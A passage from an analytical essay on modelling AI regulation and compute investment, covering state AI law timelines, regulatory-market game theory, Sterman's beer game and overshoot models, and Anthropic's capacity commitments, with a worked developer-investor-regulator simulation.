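All four state laws take effect at the beginning of a year, so the wait after signing depends heavily on the month in which the governor signs. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's Assembly passed SB 53, yet the New York law takes effect a year later. A simulation that follows each legislature's calendar would capture this, unlike one that gives every law the same average delay. In 2026 California's session ended on 31 August and the governor had until 30 September to sign, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. On that calendar, and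 barring emergency procedures, a Californian statute prompted by a model released in October 2026 could take effect in January 2028, fifteen months after the release.

The event that triggers a law is harder to identify. When Newsom signed SB 813, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that "just this week" people had learned that the most powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity. But the legislature had finished work on the bill by the end of August, so that week's warnings cannot have caused it. In the same statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney traced the law to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel, which had reported more than a year before. A forecaster who matched each law to the latest alarming event would greatly underestimate the delay between trigger and law. Forecasters can avoid this by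 recording the trigger when it happens and then waiting to see what follows.

Laws can also come before the event that makes them matter. The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and legislators then had to fit general-purpose models into a half-finished text. Start dates also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026. By contrast, Newsom's order of 18 September in California brought some deadlines for the new auditing system forward by about a year.

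### Faster tools

That order came only nine days after the laws it sped up, because an executive order doesn't need a legislative majority. Newsom had also issued an executive order in March 2026, telling state agencies to explore stricter standards for AI companies that want government contracts (California Governor's Office, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). The federal government also restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 without waiting for new legislation.

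Officials can act even faster by making a request, which they can do within days of learning about a risk, but companies can decline it or accept only part of it. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

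A modeller can include these tools by giving each its own threshold and lag. For example, a request might have a threshold of 2 and take effect at once, an executive order a threshold of 4 and a lag of two months, and a statute a threshold of 10 and a lag of fifteen months. With the signals in the first table, and assuming the early steps don't reduce the pressure, officials make a request in month 1, issue an order in month 2 and pass a statute in month 5. Labs face only a request they can refuse until the order takes effect in month 4, and the statute takes effect in month 20.

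### Copying a neighbour

Regulators who lack the time to design a rule can adopt one from another jurisdiction. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a version of the RAISE Act that covered companies based on the cost of their computing. She had already secured legislators' agreement to replace that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. When she signed the law, she said that it "builds on California's recently adopted framework" (New York Governor's Office, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). The final version also uses California's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

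In California, New York and Illinois, the definitions and thresholds spread almost unchanged, while legislators competed over how strict the duties were. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and the Illinois law includes the audits that California's legislators had taken out of SB 53. A copying rule should therefore apply to each part of a law separately.

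A simple rule sets a state's chance of passing a law in any session at *p* + *qm*, where *m* is the number of comparable states that already have one. With invented values of *p* = 5% and *q* = 10%, the chance is 5% for the first state and 25% once two others have acted. A study of US charter school laws from 1996 to 2014, summarised in PoliSciData's *Post-Punctuation Policy Shifts*, gives the rule some support. It found that states often took cues from neighbouring jurisdictions when they revised those laws. Nobody has yet estimated *q* for AI, and three states are too few to estimate it from.

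Two governments can also act alike because they are reacting to the same news. Newsom's order asked experts to study a *kill switch*, a mechanism for shutting down an AI model that is out of control. Three days later, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul said New York was considering kill switches too. She may have been copying California, or both governors may have been reacting to the warnings from AI companies that month. Copying is the better explanation if New York's eventual proposal reuses California's particular design, while a different design with the same aim would suggest that both governors were reacting to the warnings.

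### Counting operations and dollars

Both states decide which developers to regulate using proxies that anyone can check against a company's records. A *frontier model* is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have to publish basic reports on their models and report critical incidents, but only large ones have to publish a full safety framework. The decision rule therefore depends only on training compute and revenue, and not on any other factor, including what the model can do.

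The revenue test can miss strong competitors. Moonshot AI, with annualised revenue of about $300 million, would not count as a large developer under either law, even if training Kimi K3 took more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that passes the revenue mark in February also stays outside the strictest duties until the following January. The operations test can miss capable models too, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

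The proxy could work if officials kept adjusting it, but SB 53 makes that difficult. An earlier draft would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed this power, so changing the numbers requires a new statute. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027. In a simulation, the threshold for covering a lab should stay fixed for years while the labs' computing and revenue grow.

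### Regulators who learn how hard to look

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a *regulatory market*, in which the government licenses private regulators and every AI company must use one. It extends Han and colleagues' earlier Safe and Unsafe race, with 50 companies and 50 regulators. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good testing tools and staff. Regulators that pay for these catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, but earn 1 unit less before any government payment. The others never catch one. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they choose how to behave, and unsafe companies that are caught have to slow to half the speed of a safe company.

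The government cannot directly tell careful regulators from careless ones, so Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying them. A *bounty* of 1.2 units goes to a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator 1.2 units, but the government takes the money back if it discovers the regulator missed an unsafe company. By the paper's formulas, a careful regulator facing two unsafe companies under the vigilant incentive keeps the money only if it catches both, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

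| What companies do | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careless regulator does better than a careful one whatever companies do. Raising the bounty does not help for long. At 3 units, a careful regulator earns 0.8 while companies are unsafe, but the companies see that it is careful and start behaving safely. It then has nobody to catch and earns −1. The regulators stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues compare the result to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis, which largely missed new risks.

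The vigilant incentive rewards care in the bottom row, where care changes what companies do. It works if the payment is larger than the 1 unit that care costs. A rational-actor version of the model, in which regulators work out in advance how companies will respond, predicts that every regulator will be careful whenever this deters unsafe behaviour. The evolutionary version, in which regulators and companies copy their more successful peers, predicts that many will be careful but not all. When all regulators are careful, companies that are always safe do just as well as those that adapt, so the population can drift towards the always-safe companies in the top row. There a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so regulators relax and unsafe companies return. This is one of the few places where the two versions make different forecasts, since only the evolutionary one predicts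 that enforcement will slacken after a long run of good behaviour.

A larger payment to vigilant regulators is not always better, either. Above about 2.8 units, regulators profit from careful regulation even when it deters no one, so they keep punishing risk-taking when companies as a group would gain from it. A government agency that always tests carefully would eliminate unsafe behaviour in the middle region of the race, where companies are better off if all are safe but unsafe play spreads. It would also slow companies in low-risk conditions, which Bova and colleagues find greatly reduces welfare. They mostly measure welfare by what companies earn. When they add harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefits of having new AI sooner, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern, so the case against a strict agency depends on leaving out harm to the public.

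California's SB 813 creates something close to the private regulators in this model, but companies can choose whether to use them. A company that commissions an assessment gets some help if someone sues it over harm from its AI. The state pays the assessors no vigilant incentive, but it will write rules for suspending or ending their approval. If it ended the approval of assessors that missed serious problems, the threat of losing approval would work much like taking back a payment. Without that threat, companies are likely to pay more to assessors they expect to be lenient, as Bova and colleagues warn. Users could supply the pressure instead. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game between users, developers and regulators, effective regulation emerges when users can base their trust on regulators' records and enforcement is not too expensive.

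### When waiting is the sensible choice

A legislature that does nothing for two years may have made a good decision, because officials know little about a technology's risks early on, and a rule passed too soon can be costly and hard to repeal. A rational-actor modeller would ask whether waiting for evidence is worth the harm that may happen in the meantime.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new class of models is dangerous, and that a year of testing will settle the question. If they pass a rule now and the models turn out to be safe, the rule loses benefits worth 30. If they wait and the models turn out to be dangerous, the year's delay causes harm worth 40. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.8 × 30 = 24, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8, so they should wait. The two losses are equal when the chance of danger is 30/70, or about 43%. Officials who reason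 this way wait while evidence of danger builds up, then pass the rule once their estimate of the chance of danger exceeds 43%.

Careful officials facing a costly, hard-to-reverse decision can wait a long time and then act suddenly, and so can inattentive ones. The timing of a law therefore cannot by itself show whether officials were calculating or inattentive, though other evidence can. Jones and Baumgartner treat fat tails in the distribution of policy changes as a sign of disproportionate attention, but careful officials can produce them too.

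- **How officials respond to slow procedures.** If a law takes longer to come into force, waiting does more harm. Raise the harm in the example from 40 to 60, and the officials should act at a 33% chance of danger instead of 43%. Calculating officials with slow procedures therefore start earlier, on weaker evidence. Under the friction rule, more obstacles mean a later start. A researcher could compare states with long and short gaps between signing and force.
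- **Which news moves them.** The test for investors after DeepSeek R1 works here too. Calculating officials respond to new evidence, while a vivid reminder of old evidence, like the photographs from Abu Ghraib, can move inattentive ones.
- **What they do while they wait.** Waiting makes sense only if officials expect to learn something, so they should be paying for tests or expert advice. A committee can also be a way to put off a decision, so what counts is whether officials act on its findings.

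California's record on the last point supports calculation, at least in 2025. Wiener put the expert group's main ideas into SB 53 within about a month of the group's final report, and Newsom signed the bill that September, a year after rejecting a stricter one. Newsom's order of September 2026 offers another test. It gave the state until 16 November to recommend whether to require kill switches and place independent assessors inside the labs. If legislators take up the findings in 2027 whether or not there has been a new incident, that will support reasoned waiting. If the findings are not used until the next breach, the threshold rule will have predicted California's behaviour better.

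## How delays turn sensible rules into overshoot

In California, a law prompted by a model released in October takes effect about fifteen months later. AI labs wait about as long for the computing capacity they order. Because of this wait, called the *capacity lag*, labs have to order before they know how much demand there will be. Management researchers have studied such delays since Forrester's work at General Electric and have repeatedly found *overshoot*, in which firms following sensible rules order far more than they turn out to need.

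### The beer game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, measured overshoot using a board game in which four players run a beer retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and decide how much to order from the supplier above (the factory brews its own). Beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

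The public buys four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. That one step threw every team into a cycle. Players ran short, ordered more, ran shorter while they waited, ordered more again, and then received everything at once. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although the public never bought more than eight. Teams' costs averaged $2,028. The true optimum was too complicated to calculate, so Sterman took a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had and searched for its cheapest settings. A team following the rule with those settings would have spent $204.

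The same rule, with different settings, describes what the players did:

order = *L* + *a*(*G* + *bH*), and never less than zero

Here *L* is the number of cases the player expects customers to order, *G* is the player's desired stock minus actual stock (with unfilled orders counted as negative stock), and *H* is the amount the player wants to have on order minus the amount already on order. The share of the gap the player tries to close each week is *a*, and the weight the player gives to beer already on order is *b*. Costs were lowest when both were set to 1. The players averaged 0.26 for *a* and 0.34 for *b*, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of the beer they had on order.

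To see what a low *b* does, suppose a player expects orders of 8 cases, wants 14 in stock and 8 on order, owes customers 10, and already has 30 on order. The player is 24 cases short of the stock target and has 22 more on order than wanted. With the average player's settings, the next order is 8 + 0.26 × (24 − 0.34 × 22), or about 12 cases. A player with the same *a* who counted all the beer on order would order between 8 and 9. Sterman compares the first player to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet.

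Two factories in the experiment behaved in these opposite ways. Team Grizzly's factory player ignored beer in production (*b* = 0) and ordered 65% of the shortfall three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69. Team Suds's factory player counted everything in production and ordered less at the peak than the distributor did, which damped the swing.

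On average, the rule explains 71% of the variation in players' weekly orders, but when Sterman simulated whole teams with their fitted settings, the simulated costs explained only about 40% of the differences in actual costs. He kept 11 of the 48 games because players in the others had made bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to have slightly wilder swings, so excluding them probably makes the players look a little better than they were.

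After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a large rise and fall, and many said they would have done better with a forecast. But a player who ignores beer already on order will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

Sterman thinks the mistake happens across an industry, because each firm knows its own orders but not its competitors'. Similarly, an AI lab knows which data centres it has booked, but may have only a rough idea of how much capacity its rivals will offer the same customers in two years.

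### Getting big too fast

In *Getting Big Too Fast*, Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007) add this kind of delay to a model of two competing firms to test a common piece of business advice. The advice is that a firm whose costs fall as it produces more should cut prices and build capacity before its rivals do, because the extra sales will lower its costs further and give it a lead that nobody can close.

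The model's two firms sell a new product whose sales roughly follow the pattern of camcorders. Costs fall 30% each time a firm's total output to date doubles. The number of first-time buyers each year is *N*(α + *wM*/*P*), where *N* is the number of potential buyers who don't yet own the product, *M* the number who do, *P* the population, α the effect of advertising and *w* the strength of word of mouth. Sales accelerate as owners tell other people, then drop once most people who want the product have it, leaving only replacement purchases. Orders peak after about twenty years in the slow market (*w* = 0.5) and about six in the fast one (*w* = 2).

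Capacity takes a year on average to adjust, so the firms have to forecast. They extrapolate demand, much as some investors extrapolate returns:

*g* = ln(*D*/*D*ₕ)/*h*, and forecast = *D* × e^(λ*g*)

where *D* is the latest reported industry demand, *D*ₕ is demand *h* years earlier, *g* is the growth rate between them and λ is the capacity lag in years. If orders doubled from 10 million to 20 million over the past year, and *h* and λ are both one year, the forecast for next year is 40 million. The forecast is right as long as growth is steady. A longer *h* makes it less sensitive to random ups and downs but slower to register that growth has changed.

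Each firm then multiplies the forecast by the market share it wants and divides by the share of its capacity it normally uses. The aggressive firm wants at least 80% of the market and the conservative firm 50%. If firms normally use 80% of their capacity (an invented figure), the aggressive firm in this example aims for 40 million units of capacity and the conservative one for 25 million. Both also adjust to each other's plans, so the aggressive firm builds more if it sees demand that its rival won't meet, and the conservative firm cuts back if it expects a glut.

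Suppose next year's orders turn out to be 24 million instead of 40 million. An aggressive firm that wins 80% of them uses only 48% of its capacity. If both firms were aggressive, they would have 80 million units of capacity between them and use 30% of it.

Price cuts make the glut more expensive. Each firm adjusts its price gradually, lowering it when its costs fall, capacity stands idle or its market share is below target, and raising it when capacity is short or its share is above target. It never charges less than the variable cost of a unit. At the start of the simulation, variable costs are only about a quarter of total costs, so a firm with idle factories can cut its price a long way while it still has to pay for the factories.

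The table gives each firm's profit over 40 years in billions of dollars, with later profits discounted at 4% a year. With instant capacity, each firm always has exactly the capacity it needs.

| Market | Capacity | Both aggressive | Aggressive against conservative | Conservative against aggressive | Both conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (*w* = 0.5) | Instant | 3.2 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
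| Medium (*w* = 1) | Instant | 4.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Fast (*w* = 2) | Instant | 6.5 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Slow | One-year lag | −7.0 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Medium | One-year lag | −11.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Fast | One-year lag | −19.7 | −1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

When firms can add capacity instantly, the result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, as standard theory predicts. A firm earns more by being aggressive whatever its rival does, yet both earn less when both are aggressive than when both hold back. Faster growth strengthens the temptation, since the gain from turning aggressive against a conservative rival is $1.3 billion in the slow market and $1.8 billion in the fast one.

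With a one-year lag, the advice reverses once *w* passes about 1.3. In the fast market, a conservative firm does better whatever its rival does. Below 1.3, an aggressive firm still does better against a conservative rival. The payoffs there fit the game of *chicken*, although Sterman and colleagues describe it as the same prisoner's dilemma. In the slow market, a firm facing an aggressive rival earns 0.9 by holding back and loses 7.0 by being aggressive too, so each firm wants to be aggressive only if the other isn't. In equilibrium, one firm takes most of the market while the other holds back, and the payoffs don't determine which firm takes which role. A modeller who assumed a prisoner's dilemma would forecast two aggressive firms, the worst outcome for both.

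### Why faster growth reverses the advice

For the first year and a half of the fast market, neither firm can keep up with orders. Customers wait, prices rise, and both firms extrapolate the boom and order more capacity. Percentage growth is already slowing, but the firms' forecasts adjust late, and their capacity adjusts even later. Orders peak just before year six and then fall, and the aggressive firm ends up using less than half of its capacity.

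By the end of the simulation, the aggressive firm has the cost advantage it sought. Its unit costs are 57% below its rival's, a bigger gap than it achieves with instant capacity, but it loses more on idle factories than that advantage is worth. In a slow market, the firm has years to notice that growth is fading, and capacity keeps up fairly well. Halving the capacity lag to six months raises the critical *w* from 1.3 to 1.9, and cutting the delay in market data from three months to about three weeks raises it to 1.7.

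The overshoot requires both a lag and a poor forecast. A firm that knew future demand exactly could order capacity a year early and do as well as one that could add it instantly. But simple extrapolation may be about as good a forecasting rule as managers have. Sterman and colleagues cite a test of ten forecasting models on sales of durable goods, in which errors averaged more than 40% and extrapolation generally beat the models designed to predict the peak. In an earlier experiment, people running a simulated firm with a new product kept missing the peak even after a lot of practice.

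Sterman and colleagues also give the real example of JDS Uniphase, a maker of fibre-optic equipment that expanded through the boom of the late 1990s while unfilled orders piled up. When demand collapsed, the company cut 81% of its jobs, lost about $60 billion between 2001 and 2003, and its share price fell 99%. They chose this one company because it fits the pattern, so it shows that the pattern can happen, but not how often.

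Some of the simulation's assumptions work against the aggressive firm. It can't reuse its factories for the next product, nothing it learns helps with related products, and the pool of potential customers doesn't grow. Other assumptions help it, because rivals can't copy what it learns, it can add capacity in small amounts, it sees its rival's plans after only three months, and it can't go bankrupt. The one-year lag is also shorter than most estimates for real industries. Sterman and colleagues argue that relaxing the helpful assumptions would make aggression fail at even lower growth rates. They are less clear about learning. They write that a weaker learning curve makes the aggressive strategy safer, but the figures in their 2006 manuscript show the critical *w* rising from 1.3 to 1.6 when learning is much stronger. The simulation is available to download, so a modeller can rerun it before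 relying on either the text or the figures.

The firms also have only two strategies, and each keeps the one it started with, whereas a real firm could aim for 65% of the market or become cautious in year four. The simulation shows which strategy earns more, but predicting which one managers will choose requires evidence about the managers.

### Airlines and the waiting list

The camcorder model assumes a fixed lag, so it leaves out a loop that Weil (2009) describes in *Why Markets Make Mistakes*. After the United States deregulated air travel, fares fell and demand grew unusually fast for five to eight years. Airlines assumed this growth would last and ordered planes. The surge in orders lengthened the wait for delivery, so airlines had to plan further ahead. Extrapolating the growth over a longer period led them to order even more.

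Under the forecasting formula, if demand grows 20% a year and planes take two years to arrive, an airline orders enough to meet 1.44 times today's demand. If the wait grows to four years, it orders enough to meet 2.07 times today's demand, or 44% more, even though only the wait has changed. Chips and data centres also have waiting lists, so their buyers could respond the same way.

Weil adds that airlines' targets for market share could total 150% of the market or more, since newcomers planned to grow and established airlines didn't plan to shrink. Falling profits would normally have stopped the plane orders, but lenders, leasing companies and plane makers kept financing them.

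### Anthropic's growth and its orders

Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) puts quarterly growth at 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. A forecaster who assumed growth would stay at 144% would have predicted third-quarter revenue of $28.2 billion, about two-thirds too high.

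An error of that size in one quarter becomes much larger over a lab's planning period. Anthropic usually books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Extrapolating from the second quarter's revenue at 144% a quarter for five quarters gives about $1 trillion in quarterly revenue. Extrapolating from the third quarter's revenue at 47% for the same length of time gives $116 billion. Nobody at Anthropic can have believed the first number, so a modeller who applies the formula to quarterly AI revenue has to add a rule for how quickly growth fades, and that rule will affect the forecast more than anything else.

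Anthropic's projections suggest that its managers do expect growth to slow. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Digitec calculates that constant growth of 47% would bring in about $200 billion over just the next four quarters. But a company may show investors a cautious forecast and order computing based on a more optimistic one. The November filing put Anthropic's total spending commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

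So far, Anthropic has had too little computing capacity rather than too much. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) quotes, Amodei said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, since one makes money and the other loses it, an attitude close to the conservative firm's. By April, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In the third quarter the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Its purchase commitments, one part of its total commitments, had grown from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion.

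The beer game and the fast camcorder market both start with a shortage followed by a wave of orders. A company correcting an underestimate of demand would start the same way, but its later orders would differ. A lab that ignores capacity already on order would keep ordering in proportion to its current shortage, while a lab that counts that capacity would order less once booked deliveries covered its forecast. Anthropic's quarterly filings should eventually contain enough information to check which it is doing.

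The slowdown is also ambiguous, because a company that is short of computing can't sell more than it can serve, so its revenue may reflect its capacity more than customer demand. Sterman and colleagues warn against confusing sales with demand. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests other causes, including a period when rivals' models were relatively better and a possible seasonal dip, and expects growth to pick up again. OpenAI's growth has slowed too, to 18% in a quarter, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). OpenAI has signed large computing deals that assume revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

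### How computing differs from a camcorder factory

Most households buy only one camcorder, so sales in the simulation peak and then fall. AI customers pay for each use and can keep using more. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. If demand keeps growing, even slowly, it eventually uses up the surplus capacity. A lab with 66% more capacity than it can sell would fill it in about four months if demand grew 47% a quarter, in nine months at 18%, and in about two and a half years at 5%. The damage from overshoot in AI therefore depends mainly on how far growth slows.

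Capacity is also much harder to shed than to add, but the simulated firms shrink as quickly as they grow, with the same one-year lag. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that in September about 80% of Anthropic's $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or due regardless of use. The commitments to Google run until 2033 and those to Amazon until 2036. A contract with xAI for up to $84.5 billion is an exception, since most or all of it can end at 90 days' notice. A modeller should use a lag of 12 to 18 months for adding capacity and several years for most reductions, which makes overbuilding costlier than in the camcorder model.

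Anthropic could survive a bad year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due in the next twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Later bills will be harder to pay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. That is about half the revenue Anthropic expects in 2028, but about 1.5 times its current annual revenue.

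Epoch AI explains that Broadcom and Google back part of the payments on Anthropic's leased chips and data centres, which makes investors more willing to lend. An overshoot would therefore hurt these suppliers as well as Anthropic. Profits normally limit how much a company orders, and the suppliers' backing could weaken that limit, as happened when plane makers financed the airlines.

A lab can also rent out computing capacity it doesn't need. Parekh recounts in *AI* that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre reportedly got only about 11% of its chips' theoretical performance while training the Grok models, compared with 40% or more at other labs, and that Anthropic now rents capacity there. This works while another lab is short of capacity. If several labs overbuild at once, they will all try to rent out the excess, and the price will fall.

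The largest difference between an AI lab and a camcorder factory is that the lab can use spare capacity itself. Anthropic runs one pool of computing for serving customers, research and training, and less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If sales disappoint, the lab can train with the chips it already has. That doesn't cover the computing bill, and a lab short of cash might have to cut research staff or sell capacity instead. But a well-funded lab that overestimates demand could release its next model sooner, so a simulation that treats unsold computing as idle would miss one way overshoot feeds back into capability.

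## Joining developers, investors and regulators in one simulation

A developer that extrapolates demand, investors who fund growth and a regulator that waits for pressure to build can together produce a glut of computing that none of them wanted. A model with three rules and invented numbers, small enough to work through by hand, shows how.

- The developer books computing capacity four quarters ahead, assuming that demand will keep growing at its latest rate.
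- The regulator adds one unit of pressure in each quarter that demand grows by more than 10%. At four units it restricts deployment, and growth falls to 5% a quarter from the next quarter on.
- Investors fund bookings up to 2.5 times current demand, or 1.5 times if growth is below 15%.

### Eight quarters by hand

After a capability release, demand for computing grows 20% a quarter from a starting level of 100. In quarter 1 demand is 120, so the developer books 120 × 1.2⁴ = 249 units for quarter 5. Investors would have funded up to 300. The table repeats this calculation each quarter. It leaves out capacity in quarters 1 to 3, which the developer booked before the release.

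| Quarter | Demand | Regulator's pressure | Booked for four quarters later | Capacity | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 207 | – | – |
| 1 | 120 | 1 | 249 | – | – |
| 2 | 144 | 2 | 299 | – | – |
| 3 | 173 | 3 | 358 | – | – |
| 4 | 207 | 4 | 430 | 207 | 0% |
| 5 | 218 | 4 | nothing more | 249 | 14% |
| 6 | 229 | 4 | nothing more | 299 | 31% |
| 7 | 240 | 4 | nothing more | 358 | 49% |
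| 8 | 252 | 4 | nothing more | 430 | 71% |

The restriction arrives just after the developer has made its quarter 4 booking. In quarter 5 the developer sees growth of 5%, works out that it will need only 265 units in quarter 9, and stops booking. By then it has committed to four deliveries based on 20% growth.

Investors never step in. During the boom the developer asks for 2.07 times current demand, which is under their limit of 2.5, and by the time growth slows and the limit tightens to 1.5, the developer has already stopped asking. Investors who watch the same growth figure as the developer can't correct its mistake.

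If contracts keep capacity at 430, demand takes until quarter 19 to catch up. A simulation that stopped after eight quarters would end at the worst moment and miss the recovery. *Issues to Consider While Developing a System Dynamics Model* (Keating, 1999) cites a rule of thumb from control theory that a simulation should run for five times its longest delay, or 20 quarters in this case.

### Changing one assumption at a time

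| Change | Peak excess | Quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 8 |
| Capacity arrives after one quarter | 14% | 5 |
| Developer and investors see demand figures a quarter late | 95% | 9 |
| Investors always stop at 1.5 times demand | 23% | 8 |
| Regulator acts before the developer books each quarter | 49% | 7 |
| Developer foresees the restriction | 0% | – |

One formula covers both lead times and late figures. If *n* quarters pass between the developer's last good figure for demand and the delivery based on it, the peak excess is (1.2/1.05)ⁿ − 1. That is 14% for one quarter, 71% for four and 95% for five. A quarter's delay in the figures therefore raises the peak excess as much as a quarter's delay in building.

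By the same formula, if the regulator acted at two units of pressure instead of four, the excess would still peak at 71%, though of a smaller market. The peak depends heavily on how far growth drops. If the restriction cut growth only to 15%, the excess would peak at 19%. If the regulator announced the restriction in quarter 4 and applied it from quarter 9, the developer could adjust every booking in time and would have no excess. But it would also have another year of unrestricted deployment, which may be what the regulator wanted to prevent.

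Stricter investors reduce the glut but create a shortage. When they limit the developer to 1.5 times demand, it has 150 units in quarter 4 while customers want 207, a shortfall of 28%. It is still 17% short in quarter 5. Considering only overshoot would favour tight funding, which the developer's customers would probably oppose.

A modeller has to choose some order of moves and may not think of it as an assumption. If the regulator announces its decision before the developer books, the quarter 4 booking is correct and the excess peaks a quarter earlier, at 49%.

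A developer that foresees the restriction, as the rational actor in the benchmark models does, could do more than book the right capacity. It could let demand grow 20% for three quarters, which takes the regulator's pressure to three units, and then raise prices or limit access to hold growth at exactly 10%, so that the pressure never reaches four. Demand would be lower than in the original run for two quarters and higher from quarter 6, reaching 278 in quarter 8 instead of 252. A regulator that understood this would change its rule, and the modeller would then need to find an equilibrium. The behavioural model assumes that neither side thinks this far ahead, which is more plausible for the first restriction than for the third.

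### Changing two assumptions at once

Most of the table changes one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed highly cited papers across many disciplines and found this practice common and inadequate. Changing one input at a time misses *interactions*, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The paper's argument treats each input's range as one side of a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. With ten inputs, as in the worked model (counting the starting level of demand), this method leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

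In this model, the effect of late figures depends on how strict investors are. When investors are generous, late figures raise the peak excess from 71% to 95%. When investors always stop at 1.5 times demand, late figures lower the peak excess from 23% to 18%, because investors apply their limit to an old, smaller figure for demand. They also worsen the shortage during the boom, from 17% to 31% in quarter 5. Someone who had varied only one input at a time would have concluded that late figures always increase the excess.

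The investors' limit of 2.5 also seems to matter only when the lead time is longer. If capacity took six quarters to arrive, the developer would ask for almost three times current demand. Investors would refuse the part above their limit, which would lower the peak excess from 123% to 87%. Since AI developers book capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, a modeller should keep the limit.

Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying all the inputs at once, for example by drawing thousands of random combinations and running the model on each. This also tends to expose programming errors. They suggest that modellers avoid this method partly because the range of forecasts can be embarrassingly wide.

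### Spare computing and the next release

So far the chain of events ends with idle capacity. A developer could use that capacity to train its next model, which would make the chain a loop. In the original run, the spare computing adds up to 31 units by the end of quarter 5, 101 by the end of quarter 6, 219 by the end of quarter 7 and 397 by the end of quarter 8. If training the next model takes 300 units, the developer would finish it in quarter 8, using computing that the restriction on the current model had freed.

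With a one-quarter lead time, the spare computing totals only about 60 units before demand absorbs it, and the restriction doesn't lead to a new model. Whether a limit on deployment speeds up research therefore depends on how far ahead the developer had booked computing. A regulator worried about the next model would need a rule on training as well as deployment.

### Labs, funders and a regulator over forty months

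*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger simulation with the same three kinds of actor. It has six AI developers, a regulator, four kinds of funder, an organisation that tests the models, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. The main actors can follow fixed rules or use language models to decide. The version with fixed rules is easier to compare with the worked model.

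Each month the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product. The testing organisation publishes scores, accidents happen and the news outlet covers them. Customers, the regulator and the funders then respond, in that order, and new funding and penalties reach the developers the following month.

The developers react mostly to their own accidents and losses of market share. A critical accident moves 12 percentage points of a developer's budget from research to safety that month, with smaller shifts afterwards. A developer that loses more than two points of market share over three months moves three points of its budget from research to product. No rule makes a developer respond directly to a rival's release, so it reacts to a stronger competitor only when it loses customers.

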